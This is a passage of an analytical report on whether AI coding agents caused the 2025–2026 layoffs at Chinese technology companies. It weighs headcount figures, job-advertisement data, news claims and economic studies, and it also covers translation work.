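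Employers also merged roles in job advertisements. Li Meng (a pseudonym), a visual designer laid off after eight years at an internet healthcare company, told Caixin Global that employers now wanted one person for design, video editing, social media and AI image generation. Monthly pay had fallen from about 10,000 yuan to between 5,000 and 8,000. Her experience suggests that a company can save on labour even if it refills a post, by asking the new employee to do more work for lower pay.

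Finally, a company can raise its performance standards. People who can't keep up may resign, accept a small settlement or fail to get their contracts renewed. Li Meng said employers that once gave designers ten days for a project now expected it in five. A big data engineer at a technology giant told Reuters that his manager ranked staff by token use and that the ranking would count in performance reviews and promotions. He felt he was getting closer to being replaced, but he still had his job, and nobody in the investigation described losing one over a low ranking. There is less evidence that this method led to departures than there is for the other four.

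### Why companies prefer quiet cuts

The methods differ in what they cost and in how much they reveal.

| Method | What the technology company usually owes the worker | Effect on its published headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink an order for contractors | Nothing | None |
| Leave a vacancy unfilled | Nothing | Falls gradually |
| Hire fewer graduates | Nothing | Grows more slowly, or falls as others leave |
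| Merge roles and transfer staff | Nothing unless someone leaves | None from transfers |
| Raise performance standards | Nothing if the worker resigns; N or more if the company ends the contract lawfully | Falls |
| Negotiate a departure | N or more if the company proposed it | Falls |

Chinese law gives companies a reason to cut jobs in small steps. Article 41, which sets the threshold for mass-layoff procedures, doesn't specify a period over which to count dismissals. A company that dismisses a few people from different teams each month can try to argue that it never reached the threshold. If it negotiates departures instead, it also doesn't have to prove a legal ground for dismissal. Xiaomi's approach, with talks in April and departures in June, fits this pattern.

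Companies also wanted to avoid official attention. According to Reuters, Beijing wanted companies to adopt AI fast enough to transform productivity, but without pushing out so many workers that they threatened social stability. Announcing that AI had replaced 500 programmers would show progress on adoption, but could also prompt the labour bureau to contact the company. A manager could satisfy both demands by introducing AI agents publicly and reducing staff privately.

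Companies may also keep layoffs quiet for reasons unrelated to the government, so a quiet layoff doesn't prove that a company is hiding something from officials. An announcement can frighten good employees into leaving, and gradual cuts give managers time to see whether the remaining staff can cope. The music platforms that dismissed contractors too early show why a company might want to go slowly.

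American companies were much more open about linking layoffs to AI. Reuters contrasts the Chinese approach with the large AI-linked cuts announced by companies such as Meta, which contributed to public anger at AI in the West. US federal law also generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so large cuts tend to become public.

US and Chinese companies also differ in how openly they link layoffs to AI. A US executive may attribute cuts to AI when the cause was weak sales or excessive hiring, because investors like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient. A Chinese executive who attributes cuts to AI gives dismissed workers evidence they can use to claim double severance. American announcements therefore probably exaggerate AI's role and Chinese ones probably understate it, so comparing them is a poor way to judge which country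 has lost more jobs to AI.

### Whether the hidden effect is large or small

Small, unannounced layoffs could hide a large loss of work. Contractors don't appear in a technology company's headcount, graduates it never hired don't appear in any count of layoffs, and workers who sign a settlement have little reason to publicise it. Reuters's nine interviews are too few to estimate the scale of any such loss. Reuters was looking for people affected by AI, so its interviewees don't represent technology workers in general.

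The cuts could equally have gone unannounced because they are small. The July articles about Meituan and Xiaomi on other Chinese news sites largely retell what the same few employees told Caixin, so they add little independent evidence. Many workers told Caixin Global that AI was not the only cause of layoffs, and that falling revenue and the weak economy remained the main pressures.

The pattern across companies supports those workers. The best-documented cuts were at Meituan, Xiaomi and Baidu, which all had falling profits or a shrinking main business. Tencent and ByteDance also used coding agents heavily, but the later reports about them describe reorganisations and only three confirmed departures. If agents alone were driving layoffs, cuts at these two companies should have been easier to find. But both could have dismissed contractors or slowed hiring without anyone reporting it, and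 both had new AI businesses that could take in staff from other teams.

Financial trouble probably determined which companies cut jobs first. AI made it easier for them to cut more jobs, because managers could expect the remaining staff to maintain output. It also gave companies less reason to refill those jobs when business improved.

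## The Beijing layoffs and the reports of August 2026

Most of the workers quoted in the press that June and July were anonymous. On 24 August 2026 the Associated Press reported on Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer who gave his full name. His Beijing employer had laid him off, along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked about AI and coding jobs.

Until recently, Fei doubted that AI could program perfectly, but his bosses thought it was close enough. He told Chan and Fu that mid-level coders are now "essentially replaceable in most of the cases" and that people have to use AI because everyone else does. He is taking a career break and making short videos about ordinary people's lives. The videos don't earn him a living, and he hasn't decided what to do next.

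Chan and Fu don't name the employer or give the date of the cuts, the colleagues' jobs, the severance or the company's stated reason. Because the company is unnamed, outsiders can't check whether it was losing money. The missing date also makes it unclear which coding tools the company had, since a layoff in the autumn of 2025 would have come before most of the improvements of early 2026. The 160 colleagues may have included salespeople, testers and office staff, so the case doesn't show that AI replaced 160 programmers.

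### What the boss's question proves

A company needs time to prepare a layoff of this size, so AI may not have been the cause, even though the order of events suggests it was. If the company followed the mass-layoff rule, it had to inform the union or the staff 30 days ahead, which was before the boss spoke to Fei. If it negotiated departures instead, it still had to choose the people and work out their severance.

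LatePost's *AI 写了 90% 代码，大厂程序员的煎熬时刻* (2026), based on interviews with more than ten programmers, shows how long this can take. Zhang Rui, a manager at another internet company, learned before the Lunar New Year that he had to cut nearly a quarter of his team of almost 100. He spent the holiday deciding whom to dismiss and told them in the weeks after work resumed. Fei's employer had therefore probably decided, or nearly decided, on its cuts by the time his boss asked about AI.

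The boss may have wanted to know whether AI could help the remaining programmers cope. The boss may also have been looking for a way to justify cuts the company was making for financial reasons, or chatting about a subject that came up in many offices that year.

A boss's question is weak evidence that AI caused a particular layoff, because many bosses were asking the same question. To use invented percentages, if bosses ask it shortly before 80% of layoffs caused by AI and 50% of other layoffs, and the two kinds are otherwise equally likely, then hearing the question raises the probability of AI from 50% to about 62%. With the same 50% for other layoffs, the probability can't rise above about 67%, even if every boss asks the question before a layoff caused by AI.

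LatePost describes a case with better evidence of displacement. Zhao Shu, a front-end engineer at a large internet company in Shanghai, built web pages for merchants at the request of back-end colleagues. Once those colleagues could write front-end code with AI, she received fewer requests. After two or three months she had no work, and in June the company told her she was losing her job. Her account is also one-sided, and LatePost doesn't name the company, but the account explains how AI took over her tasks before she lost the job. Chan and Fu give no such information about Fei's last weeks at work.

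Zhang's case shows that a company can also cut jobs before AI is ready to do them. His company's businesses were still profitable, and the company hadn't yet built the tools and workflows it needed to rely on coding agents. If AI was the reason for the cuts, managers were acting on what they expected it to do. Fei's bosses may have done the same, since they had more confidence in AI than he did.

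Fei may not know the reason. *AI 砍掉的第一批大厂人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 36Kr, attributes that summer's layoffs to a mix of gains from AI, weak growth or fierce competition in older businesses, and the cost of investing in new AI products. Many of those laid off couldn't tell which mattered most.

### The rest of the Associated Press report

Chan and Fu open a wider article on work in China with Fei's story, and also cover a translator, a scriptwriter and a chemistry teacher. They call Fei's experience "an increasingly common scenario" but don't count similar layoffs. Their only figure for the scale of the cuts is that Chinese technology giants have "cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly due to AI". Restructured jobs can include transfers to other teams, and Chan and Fu don't specify how much of the total was due to AI.

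They also cite IDC's finding that 47.5% of Chinese industrial enterprises said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6% in 2024. The fivefold rise shows how quickly companies were trying the technology, but it covers industrial enterprises and is weak evidence of how many programmers a software company needs. He Shujing, the Plenum analyst, told them that AI lets almost anyone do tasks that once required special training, particularly in software development and multimedia. She expected people with narrow roles in those fields to face the greatest risk. Zhao Shu's job fits that description well, and Fei's may too, but his duties are unknown.

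Fortune republished the article under a headline about the boss's question and the layoff that followed two weeks later. The American broadcaster PBS carried the same text under a calmer headline, as Chan and Fu's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026), so the two versions count as one source.

The story became more definite as it spread. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses AI to summarise news articles for its monitor of harm from AI. One entry, *AI Adoption in China Leads to Widespread Job Losses and Worker Anxiety* (2026), reports that "over 160" colleagues, rather than "about 160", lost their jobs "as AI replaces human roles". It classifies the case as one in which AI directly caused harm, which Chan and Fu never established. The OECD notes that such entries don't represent its official views.

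### Where the IANS articles come from

Two articles from the Indian news agency IANS, published on 8 and 17 August, contain much bolder claims. Both summarize reporting by the Daily Mirror. *China’s overworked tech force now faces mass AI-driven layoffs* (2026) identifies this as the Sri Lankan newspaper, but the 17 August article says only "Daily Mirror", which many readers would take to mean the British tabloid. IANS doesn't give titles or bylines for the original articles, which are hard to find. The two summaries overlap so much that they may draw on the same original article.

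Some of the newspaper's figures have recognisable sources. An IANS summary from 9 July repeats an estimate that 9.6% of Chinese jobs are at high risk from AI, the same figure as Citibank's. The summary's figure of 12,000 job cuts at JD.com may be outdated, since it matches one that Fortune (2019) attributed to the American news site The Information, which had heard it from investors. The claim on 8 August that Alibaba had cut 30–40% of its workforce probably also comes from the July figures, which show its headcount falling by 34%.

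Other statements are wrong or too broad. The Daily Mirror described companies as cutting staff while their profits grew, but Meituan made a large loss in 2025. The newspaper also accused the Communist Party of staying silent about the layoffs, although by July the labour ministry had promised a policy on AI and jobs, and courts had publicised rulings in favour of dismissed workers.

The 17 August IANS article is more cautious. It mentions concern that fewer programmers could produce much more software, but leaves out the most extreme comparisons. It also gives a better sense of what a layoff can do to a household. One woman with a master's degree from an elite university had been out of work for six months and had a $2,400 mortgage. If that is her monthly payment, it is about 17,000 yuan at seven yuan to the dollar, or roughly four-fifths of the average monthly wage at the sector's non-private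 employers in 2025. Her story is plausible, but she is anonymous and IANS doesn't say who interviewed her.

IANS also describes employees in their 30s and 40s as particularly vulnerable. Chinese reports from July are more mixed. Lin Yue, a back-end engineer who spoke to 36Kr, lost his job at the travel company Ctrip about a year after graduating. He earned 25,000 yuan a month and thought he was an obvious choice, because his severance was low and older colleagues knew the business better. But an employee quoted in Time Weekly's *管理层也不好干了！* (2026) said that the best-paid people in their team were the most at risk, even those with top performance ratings.

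The word "mass" in the 8 August headline is also disputable. The Wire China (2026) reported on 7 June that China had not seen waves of large-scale layoffs like those in the United States. Many programmers then lost their jobs at the end of June. LatePost describes a Meituan department in which 30% of staff received layoff notices, and a technical team at Alibaba's travel service Fliggy where half the desks were empty. "Mass layoffs" fairly describes what happened in such departments, but not necessarily across the industry.

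### One agent for 100 people

On 8 August, IANS quoted the Daily Mirror's claims that one AI agent "can replace the work of 100 people" and that a company with 50 programmers now matches the productivity of 5,000. Neither claim comes with a source, a company name or a description of the work.

The claims also contradict each other. The explanation for the second is that each programmer directs hundreds of AI systems. If every system did the work of 100 people, 50 programmers with 200 systems each would do the work of a million. Eleven such companies could do the work of almost everyone employed by China's software and IT services companies at the end of 2023. A third claim in the same article, that AI lets an engineer finish a month's project in a week, implies that engineers work only about four times as fast with AI.

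Under the productivity formula, however fast AI makes some tasks, it can multiply output per person by at most 1 / (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of working time those tasks used to take. The table shows the largest share of working time that all other work could have taken for each claim to be true, with two measured results for comparison.

| Claim or result | Output per person multiplied by | Most time that all other work could take |
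|---|---|---|
| Microsoft engineers using coding agents | 1.24 | 81% |
| Main estimate by He and colleagues | 1.46 | 68% |
| A month's project in a week | about 4 | 25% |
| Ten days' work in one day, as bosses now expect according to LatePost | 10 | 10% |
| 50 programmers equal 5,000 | 100 | 1% |

For the largest claim to be true, a programmer would have to fit every meeting, conversation with a customer and decision about what to build into 1% of a 40-hour week, or 24 minutes. Agents can also test and review code, so *s* may be larger than the share of time spent on coding. But even if AI did 80% of the job instantly, output would rise only fivefold. Directing agents also takes time. A programmer with 200 of them has less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

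A hundredfold gain is possible on a single task. Ant's assistant, for example, could finish in minutes a front-end task that used to take half a day. The Daily Mirror may have applied a result like this to whole jobs.

The fourfold claim is more believable, at least for new products. A former ByteDance product manager, now an executive at an AI start-up, told 36Kr that a demo now takes two weeks, compared with two months at ByteDance. The executive attributed part of the speedup to the start-up's simpler organisation. A demo also needs less testing than software that millions of customers already use, so the comparison is weak evidence about most programming at a large company.

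### The 130,000 layoffs

IANS also repeated the Daily Mirror's claim that China's five major internet companies had cut more than 130,000 employees in 18 months. It gave no source for the number, such as company accounts or a named analyst. In its July summary, IANS named the companies as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Baidu, but first put the cuts at nearly 130,000 jobs "over the past year" and then at more than 130,000 in 18 months.

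The July summary gives separate figures for only two of the five companies. Alibaba's headcount fell from about 194,000 to 128,000, and Baidu cut nearly 10,000 employees. These reductions total about 76,000, so Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan would have to account for the other 54,000. Meituan said that fewer than 2,000 people had left in the two months when its layoffs drew the most attention.

A company's headcount can also fall without layoffs. Alibaba attributed much of its decrease in the 2025 financial year to the sale of the supermarket group Sun Art, according to Global Neighbours' *AI Hiring Thaw Helps Relieve Tech Talent Glut in China*. The sale removed Sun Art's employees from Alibaba's headcount but didn't itself end their jobs.

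The number also looks high beside a worldwide count. The tracking site Layoffs.fyi recorded 124,636 technology layoffs in 2025 and 121,516 in 2026 by late June, according to 智东西's *超12万人被裁！AI“血洗”科技圈* (2026). The claimed layoffs at five Chinese companies would equal more than half of that total. The comparison can't disprove the claim, because a tracker can easily miss layoffs that companies never announce.

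The claim was already circulating before IANS published its July summary. OECD's *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption* (2026), an entry dated 6 July, gives the same total and attributes it "primarily" to AI, but it is also an AI-generated summary, so it adds no independent evidence. Chan and Fu, writing more than two weeks after IANS repeated the number in August, estimate that "tens of thousands" of jobs were cut or restructured, which is vaguer but much easier to defend.

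## What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show about AI's share of the job losses

Alibaba's workforce shrank by 66,123 people in 2025, about half the 130,000 job cuts that IANS attributed to five Chinese internet companies. The entire decrease came in the first three months of the year and was mostly due to the sale of Alibaba's retail chains. Excluding the shop workers, the company figures show far fewer layoffs than the headlines did. The recruitment data and the academic studies point to a larger role for AI, though mostly in whom companies hire and what they pay.

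### Headcounts at Alibaba and Tencent

*Inside Alibaba's reset* (Poddar, 2026) reports that Alibaba's workforce fell from 194,320 at the end of 2024 to 128,197 at the end of 2025, and that the company had exited the supermarket group Sun Art and the department store chain Intime. Quarterly figures in Stock Analysis' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (SGX:HBBD)* (2026) show when the decrease happened. The 2023 figures below are calculated from the yearly changes listed there. The figures for Tencent come from Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3*.

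| End of | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 235,216 | |
| December 2023 | 219,260 | |
| March 2024 | 204,891 | |
| June 2024 | 198,162 | |
| September 2024 | | 108,823 |
| December 2024 | 194,320 | |
| March 2025 | 124,320 | |
| June 2025 | 123,711 | |
| September 2025 | 126,661 | 115,076 |
| December 2025 | 128,197 | |

Alibaba's headcount fell by 70,000 between January and March 2025, then rose by 3,877 over the next nine months. MEXC's *Alibaba (BABA) Cuts 34% of Workforce in 2025 as Retail Units Sold* (2026) attributes the year's decrease largely to the sale of its offline retail businesses.

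Alibaba's headcount had already fallen by 17% between March 2023 and December 2024, before coding agents could do much. The company could have kept dismissing people while it grew after March 2025, because a company that loses 10,000 employees and hires 13,877 reports the same increase as one that loses nobody and hires 3,877. The totals also leave out contractors and end before the layoffs of spring 2026.

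Tencent's workforce grew by 6,253 people, or 5.7%, in the year to September 2025. By then 90% of its engineers used CodeBuddy, and the company reported that AI had raised research and development productivity by 20%, according to Parameter's *Tencent stock gaming and AI propel earnings past Wall Street expectations*. A 20% gain would have let Tencent produce the same output with 17% fewer developers, but it hired more people while its profit grew by nearly 20%. Morningstar's *Tencent Holdings Ltd*, an undated profile that lists a financial year ending in December 2026, gives 114,848 employees, so there is no sign of a large cut since then.

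### What remains of the 130,000

The 18 months in IANS's claim run from about January 2025 to June 2026, so they include the quarter when Alibaba's headcount fell by 70,000. Subtracting Alibaba's net decrease for 2025 leaves about 64,000 of the 130,000 cuts. More specific figures account for only about 12,000 of those: nearly 10,000 at Baidu, according to IANS, and the fewer than 2,000 departures that Meituan acknowledged.

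The other 52,000 or so cuts are hard to attribute to particular companies. Tencent was growing for at least part of the period. Meituan employed 112,123 people in 2025, so if half of those cuts were there, it would have lost nearly a quarter of its staff.

The five companies probably laid off more than 12,000 people, because that figure excludes contractors and employees whom Alibaba dismissed and replaced. But a total of 130,000 would be plausible only if ByteDance or Meituan had cut jobs on a scale that nobody has documented.

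### Job advertisements

Companies that need fewer people usually stop advertising jobs before they dismiss staff, so recruitment data can show a change earlier than headcounts do. The recruitment platform Zhaopin compared hiring demand in the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, and Caixin Global published the results.

| Type of job | Change in hiring demand |
|---|---|
| Editing | −29% |
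| Customer service | −23% |
| Visual design | −21% |
| AI engineers | +17% |
| AI trainers and similar basic data jobs | +17% |
| Jobs requiring language-model skills | +73% |
| AI product managers | +81% |

The jobs in decline consist largely of writing, answering questions and making images, which language models and image generators do cheaply. But the percentages are given without the number of vacancies. If Zhaopin had 100,000 vacancies for visual designers and 10,000 that required language-model skills, the design vacancies would have fallen by 21,000 and the language-model vacancies risen by only 7,300. The categories may also overlap, since advertisements for AI product managers are likely to ask for language-model skills.

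Part of the decline could reflect how jobs are classified, because employers were merging design with other work, as the designer Li Meng found. If Zhaopin classes a merged job as social media work, it counts one fewer design vacancy even though the company still wants a designer. Advertising budgets also shrink in a weak economy, which reduces demand for editors and designers whether or not AI can do their work.

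The list does not include ordinary programmers. The closest category is AI engineers, but demand for web developers could fall even as demand for people who build AI products grows.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC, which sells advice on adopting AI, covers a longer period in *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026), using job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. PwC sorted occupations in mainland China into four groups by "exposure", meaning how far AI can currently perform their tasks. In 2025 the most exposed group had 47% fewer advertisements than in 2018, while the least exposed group had 16% more.

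The dates weaken this as evidence of displacement. Job advertising peaked in 2022, before most companies had any generative AI to use. Advertisements that asked for AI skills then fell from 766,000 in 2022 to 368,000 in 2023, and AI is very unlikely to have been replacing the people who build it. PwC attributes that fall to cost-cutting and a halt to expansion in the industries with the most demand for AI staff. The same cutbacks would have affected many other office jobs, which tend to be highly exposed to AI.

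In 2025, as coding tools improved quickly, job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI rose from about 4.4 million to 4.6 million, while those in less exposed occupations fell. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI had been the main force in that year's labour market. However, the most exposed group includes millions of office vacancies, so its total could have risen even if programming vacancies fell. The agents that worried programmers most also arrived only at the end of the year.

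PwC warns that the advertisements may represent only part of the mainland labour market. They cover finance, professional services and technology better than less formal work, which makes comparisons between office and manual jobs less reliable.

PwC's worldwide results are much more positive than the long mainland series. Staff numbers grew by 52% at the companies most exposed to AI and by 36% at the least exposed. The gap may reflect faster growth in industries such as software, which are more exposed to AI than building. PwC benefits commercially from the idea that companies that adopt AI grow, but this gives it no reason to exaggerate the fall in mainland job advertisements.

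The advertisements support workers' accounts of jobs that demand more. In the group most exposed to AI, the average occupation gained 298 new skills between 2019 and 2025, compared with 106 in the least exposed group. PwC counted a skill as new if advertisements mentioned it more than ten times in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019. Skills pass that threshold more easily in occupations with many advertisements, so the measure exaggerates the difference.

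### Unemployment and graduates

*China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026) cites official figures showing that China's urban unemployment rate averaged 5.2% in 2025 and that the economy created 12.67 million new urban jobs. Even if all 130,000 claimed cuts had been real layoffs, they would equal about 1% of one year's new urban jobs. That is too few to show up in an unemployment rate averaged across the whole urban workforce.

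Larger job losses could also fail to show up in the unemployment rate. If a tenth of the 11.071 million people who worked for software and IT companies at the end of 2023 lost their jobs, about 1.1 million people would need other work. Many would soon find it, because few households can go long without an income. A programmer who drives for a ride-hailing platform counts as employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't measure the loss of pay or career.

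The record 12.7 million graduates of 2026 slightly outnumbered the new urban jobs created in 2025. Some graduates go on to further study and others replace people who retire, so the two numbers needn't match. But with so many people looking for a first job, unemployment among those aged 16 to 24 would be a problem even without coding agents. A higher rate could mean that companies had given junior work to AI, or just that more graduates were competing for the same jobs.

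Employment in software would be a more direct measure, but the detailed count comes from an economic census taken every five years. The latest count, for the end of 2023, can serve only as a baseline for measuring the effect of agents.

These totals can't isolate AI's effect on employment. That would require knowing how many people would have had jobs in the same year without AI, which no statistical office can observe. Economists try to estimate this number by comparing jobs that AI can affect with jobs that it can't.

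### Studies that compare more and less exposed jobs

Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), two economists at Peking University, review such studies in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a paper on AI and inequality published in August. These studies usually begin with a measure of exposure. Zhang Dandan and colleagues (2025) built one for China from about 1.25 million job advertisements on Zhaopin from January 2018 to May 2024. They matched the duties in each advertisement to a list of 2,087 work activities and used an AI tool to score how easily a language model could take over each activity. They averaged the scores, weighting important duties more heavily.

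For example, if writing code makes up 70% of a job and scores 0.9, and meeting customers makes up 30% and scores 0.2, the job's exposure is 0.69. (These scores are invented.) A researcher can then check whether pay or vacancies changed more in jobs with high scores after a new AI tool appeared. If pay falls by 25% in exposed jobs and by 5% in the others, the researcher attributes the 20-percentage-point difference to AI. This is correct only if pay in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

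The result closest to programming comes from Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan (2026), who studied more than five million advertisements for online part-time jobs from July 2022 to June 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. The most exposed jobs included programming, translation, design, writing and online editing. They found that ChatGPT reduced daily pay in exposed jobs by about 19.9% on average, and traced the decrease to lower demand from employers rather than a sudden increase in people looking for such work. Pay fell most in better-paid jobs and jobs done online.

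A fall of a fifth within months is large, and it came in the same winter that China ended its Covid lockdowns. Restaurants and shops could suddenly use more part-time staff, and working from home lost some of its advantage, so pay for online work might have fallen behind even without AI. ChatGPT also wasn't officially available in mainland China, which makes such a quick effect more surprising. It is believable that AI reduced pay, because a client can switch from a freelancer to an AI tool without dismissing anyone, but there is some doubt about the exact size of the effect.

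Hu, Gai and Pan (2026) studied earlier years and found the opposite effect on the number of jobs. On balance, AI added about 1.137 million vacancies between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6% of all new vacancies on the recruitment platform. The study combined job advertisements with patents and divided each occupation's exposure to AI into tasks that are easy for AI to learn, tasks that are hard for it to learn, and new tasks. It treated the easy tasks as work that AI would replace and the hard ones as work where AI would help people.

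Internet companies were growing fast in those years, and the AI of the time mostly sorted, recommended and recognised things. It couldn't write a working program. Patents are also a poor measure of how much companies use AI, as Li Lixing and Wang point out, because most buy it from someone else. The result is good evidence that AI doesn't always reduce hiring, but it can't be applied to 2026.

Other studies show changes in the kind of worker that employers want:

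| Study | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Tian (2025) | Online job advertisements | Flexible workers' share of labour demand rises by 1.13 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure |
| Mo, Wang and Li (2026) | 73 million advertisements from 2.54 million companies, 2014–2024 | AI skills earn about 8% more |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | 1.62 million matches between jobs and applicants, January 2021 to July 2025 | In exposed occupations, applicants' education fits the job better after ChatGPT, and employers ask for more education and skill |

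A company one standard deviation above the average is more exposed than roughly five in six others, if exposure follows a bell curve. The shift to flexible work is therefore modest, but how it happens matters for programmers. Liu, Zhang and Tian found that companies combined AI with cheaper flexible workers to replace some full-time staff who had low pay, little education and little experience. A company can do this while its total demand for labour stays the same or grows, and the people who lose permanent jobs still have reason to blame AI.

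Research in the United States has found clearer harm to workers at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), whom Li Lixing and Wang cite, used payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to other workers. Employment of more experienced people in those occupations held steady or rose. The Chinese studies don't show a comparable fall, but this may be because of their dates and their reliance on job advertisements, which show whom companies want to hire rather than whom they employ.

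Exposure to AI also differs from use of it. Li Lixing and Wang cite an estimate, based on job advertisements, that about 25% of listed Chinese companies had adopted generative AI by the end of 2025. The method misses companies that buy a tool without hiring anyone to run it, so the true share was probably higher. Even so, many exposed programmers may have worked for companies that hadn't adopted AI. If so, a study that ranks jobs by exposure will understate AI's effect at companies that use it. Such a study can also overstate the effect if exposed industries were in trouble for other reasons.

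None of the Chinese studies that estimate AI's effect on pay or hiring uses data from after July 2025, so none estimates the effect of the coding agents of 2026. Any argument about whether AI caused that year's layoffs therefore has to rely on weaker evidence.

### Four explanations for the layoffs

Companies could have cut the same jobs for several reasons. Each reason should leave a different pattern.

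| Main cause | Where job losses should appear |
|---|---|
| AI does the programmers' work | In coding jobs at the heaviest users of agents, even where business is growing |
| Money moves from staff to computing power | At companies with the fastest-growing investment in AI, including their profitable departments |
| AI is a convenient excuse | At companies that cite AI but use little of it, and that soon hire for the same jobs |
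| Weak revenue forces cuts that AI makes bearable | In businesses with falling revenue or profit, with few posts refilled afterwards |

The evidence that AI is replacing developers is stronger than it appears from the headcounts alone. AI agents improved sharply from November 2025, so data that end in 2025 miss most of their effect. If output stayed the same, the productivity gains measured at Microsoft and by He and colleagues would let companies do without a fifth to a third of developers. Companies can make these cuts quietly by dropping contractors and hiring fewer graduates. The fall in pay for online part-time work and the experience of the front-end engineer Zhao Shu are also consistent with replacement.

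The available figures don't show that the heaviest users of AI cut the most developers, which they should have done if AI were driving the job losses. Tencent grew while nearly all its engineers used an AI coding tool. Xiaomi's research and development staff also grew in the first quarter of 2026, after AI agents had improved. AI probably did replace some front-end developers, testers and freelancers in particular teams, but there is little sign that it had made programmers unnecessary throughout any large company by mid-2026.

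Alibaba's accounts are the clearest evidence that money is moving into computing power. Alibaba Group (2026) reported capital spending of 67.7 billion yuan between April and June 2026, 75% more than a year earlier, as it invested in AI infrastructure. It spent another 50.5 billion in the next three months, up 60% from a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Caixin reported that Alibaba's AI investment had reached 190 billion yuan by August, and that chief executive Eddie Wu said the company could earn this back within three years.

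The spending was already hurting profits. Alibaba's adjusted operating profit fell by 11.5 billion yuan in the June quarter, and the losses of the division that develops its AI models and apps grew by 10.6 billion. The company spent 44.7 billion yuan more on operations and capital investment than its operations brought in. A manager in another division of such a company may well have to cut staff, even if AI can't do any of the work those staff do.

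Savings on wages are nevertheless too small to pay for the equipment. If each of Alibaba's 128,197 employees costs it 500,000 yuan a year, the entire workforce costs about 16 billion yuan a quarter, while capital spending in the June quarter was 29 billion yuan higher than a year before. Dismissing 10,000 people would save only 1.25 billion yuan a quarter. Accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over several years, so the saving would matter more for reported profit than for cash. Even so, AI spending more plausibly put general pressure on budgets than led companies to cut programmers specifically to pay for processors. In the third quarter of 2025, Alibaba spent 31.5 billion yuan on capital projects and still added almost 3,000 employees.

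A company can blame AI to make dismissals caused by weak sales or poor management look like progress. The Guangzhou company that dismissed the designer Wei is close to an example, because it cited AI but still needed a designer. Managers might also blame AI in private because that sounds less like their own failure.

This explanation fits China's large companies badly, though. Meituan and Xiaomi didn't publicly blame AI for their cuts, and doing so would have helped dismissed workers claim double severance. Most of the claims that AI caused the layoffs came from workers and journalists, who didn't need to justify any dismissals.

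Weak business explains more of the documented job cuts than any other factor. Meituan, Xiaomi and Baidu were all in financial difficulty and would have had to save money in 2026 even without AI.

Alibaba's case is less clear because its total revenue was growing. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026) reports that revenue from AI cloud and computing rose 53%. But in the June quarter, revenue from the fees and advertising that merchants pay for on its Chinese shopping sites had fallen by 7%. Alibaba said this revenue would have grown by 1% without the accounting effect of a new programme for merchants. Even by Alibaba's measure, then, its oldest business was barely growing, and a programmer there could lose a job while the company expanded.

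It is harder to establish how many more jobs companies cut because they had AI. Suppose a company with falling revenue would have dismissed 60 people without AI, but dismisses 100 because it expects AI agents to keep output up. If revenue had held, it would have dismissed nobody. Then 40 of the layoffs wouldn't have happened without AI, and all 100 wouldn't have happened without the fall in revenue. These shares add up to 140%, so there is no single correct percentage for AI, even with perfect information.

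AI's share of the 2026 job cuts will be easiest to judge when business improves. If Meituan and Xiaomi return to healthy profits and hire developers at the old rate again, AI probably contributed little. If they release as much software as before with the smaller teams, it contributed a good deal, and many of the lost jobs won't come back.

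## Translation, micro-drama and delivery work, 2024 to 2026

AI's effect on paid work is easier to see in China's film studios than in its software companies. Sets for low-budget phone dramas emptied within weeks of a new AI video model's release in February 2026. Translators lost pay over a longer period, while robots were still mostly a future threat to couriers.

### Translation

Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that he had been helping to train an AI model to translate. This had brought him more work, at least temporarily, but he said the industry paid less than half what it had years earlier.

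He didn't specify whether he meant the rate per word or a translator's total income. The two can differ widely, because a language model drafts an ordinary document in seconds and the translator only corrects it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a translator used to translate 3,000 characters a day at 0.15 yuan each and now corrects 7,500 at 0.06 yuan each. The rate has fallen by 60%, but the translator still earns 450 yuan a day. But the client needs only 40% as many translators for the same amount of text, so those who can't find enough drafts to correct lose most of their income.

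A commentary by 马江博 (2026), *这是今年跌得最惨的专业*, lists everyday communication, written translation of documents and basic interpreting as work that AI can mostly do, though it still has difficulty checking complex texts. Li Qiang of the recruitment platform Zhaopin told Caixin Global that demand for translators fell sharply in 2024 and began to recover by 2026, but that companies now wanted translators who could also negotiate, receive clients and handle cultural differences.

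Universities have been closing language programmes. The University of Science and Technology of China plans to abolish its English degree, according to 马江博. In 2025 East China Normal University stopped admitting undergraduates in translation and German, and Beijing Language and Culture University suspended admissions to seven master's programmes in translation. Other universities have merged departments. Wuhan Textile University combined its foreign language school with its media school, as Yicai's *Chinese Universities Adjust Foreign Language Schools to Expand Into New Fields* reports, and Ma Liang (2026), in *AI来了，不止外语专业会消失*, names six more institutions that merged or reorganised theirs. One university went further and decided to replace English lessons with courses in intercultural communication, according to Peng (2026), in *Will AI kill English classes?*

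The national figures are larger but cover every subject. *Chinese universities cut 30% of degrees in AI-focused overhaul* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that universities ended or suspended 12,200 undergraduate programmes between 2021 and 2025 and added 10,200, a net loss of 2,000. Its headline overstates the change, since *China's universities cut 12,000 'obsolete' degrees amid race to embrace AI era* (Yang, 2026) reports that the overhaul "affected" over 30% of programmes. Universities dropped arts and languages, among other subjects, in favour of technology.

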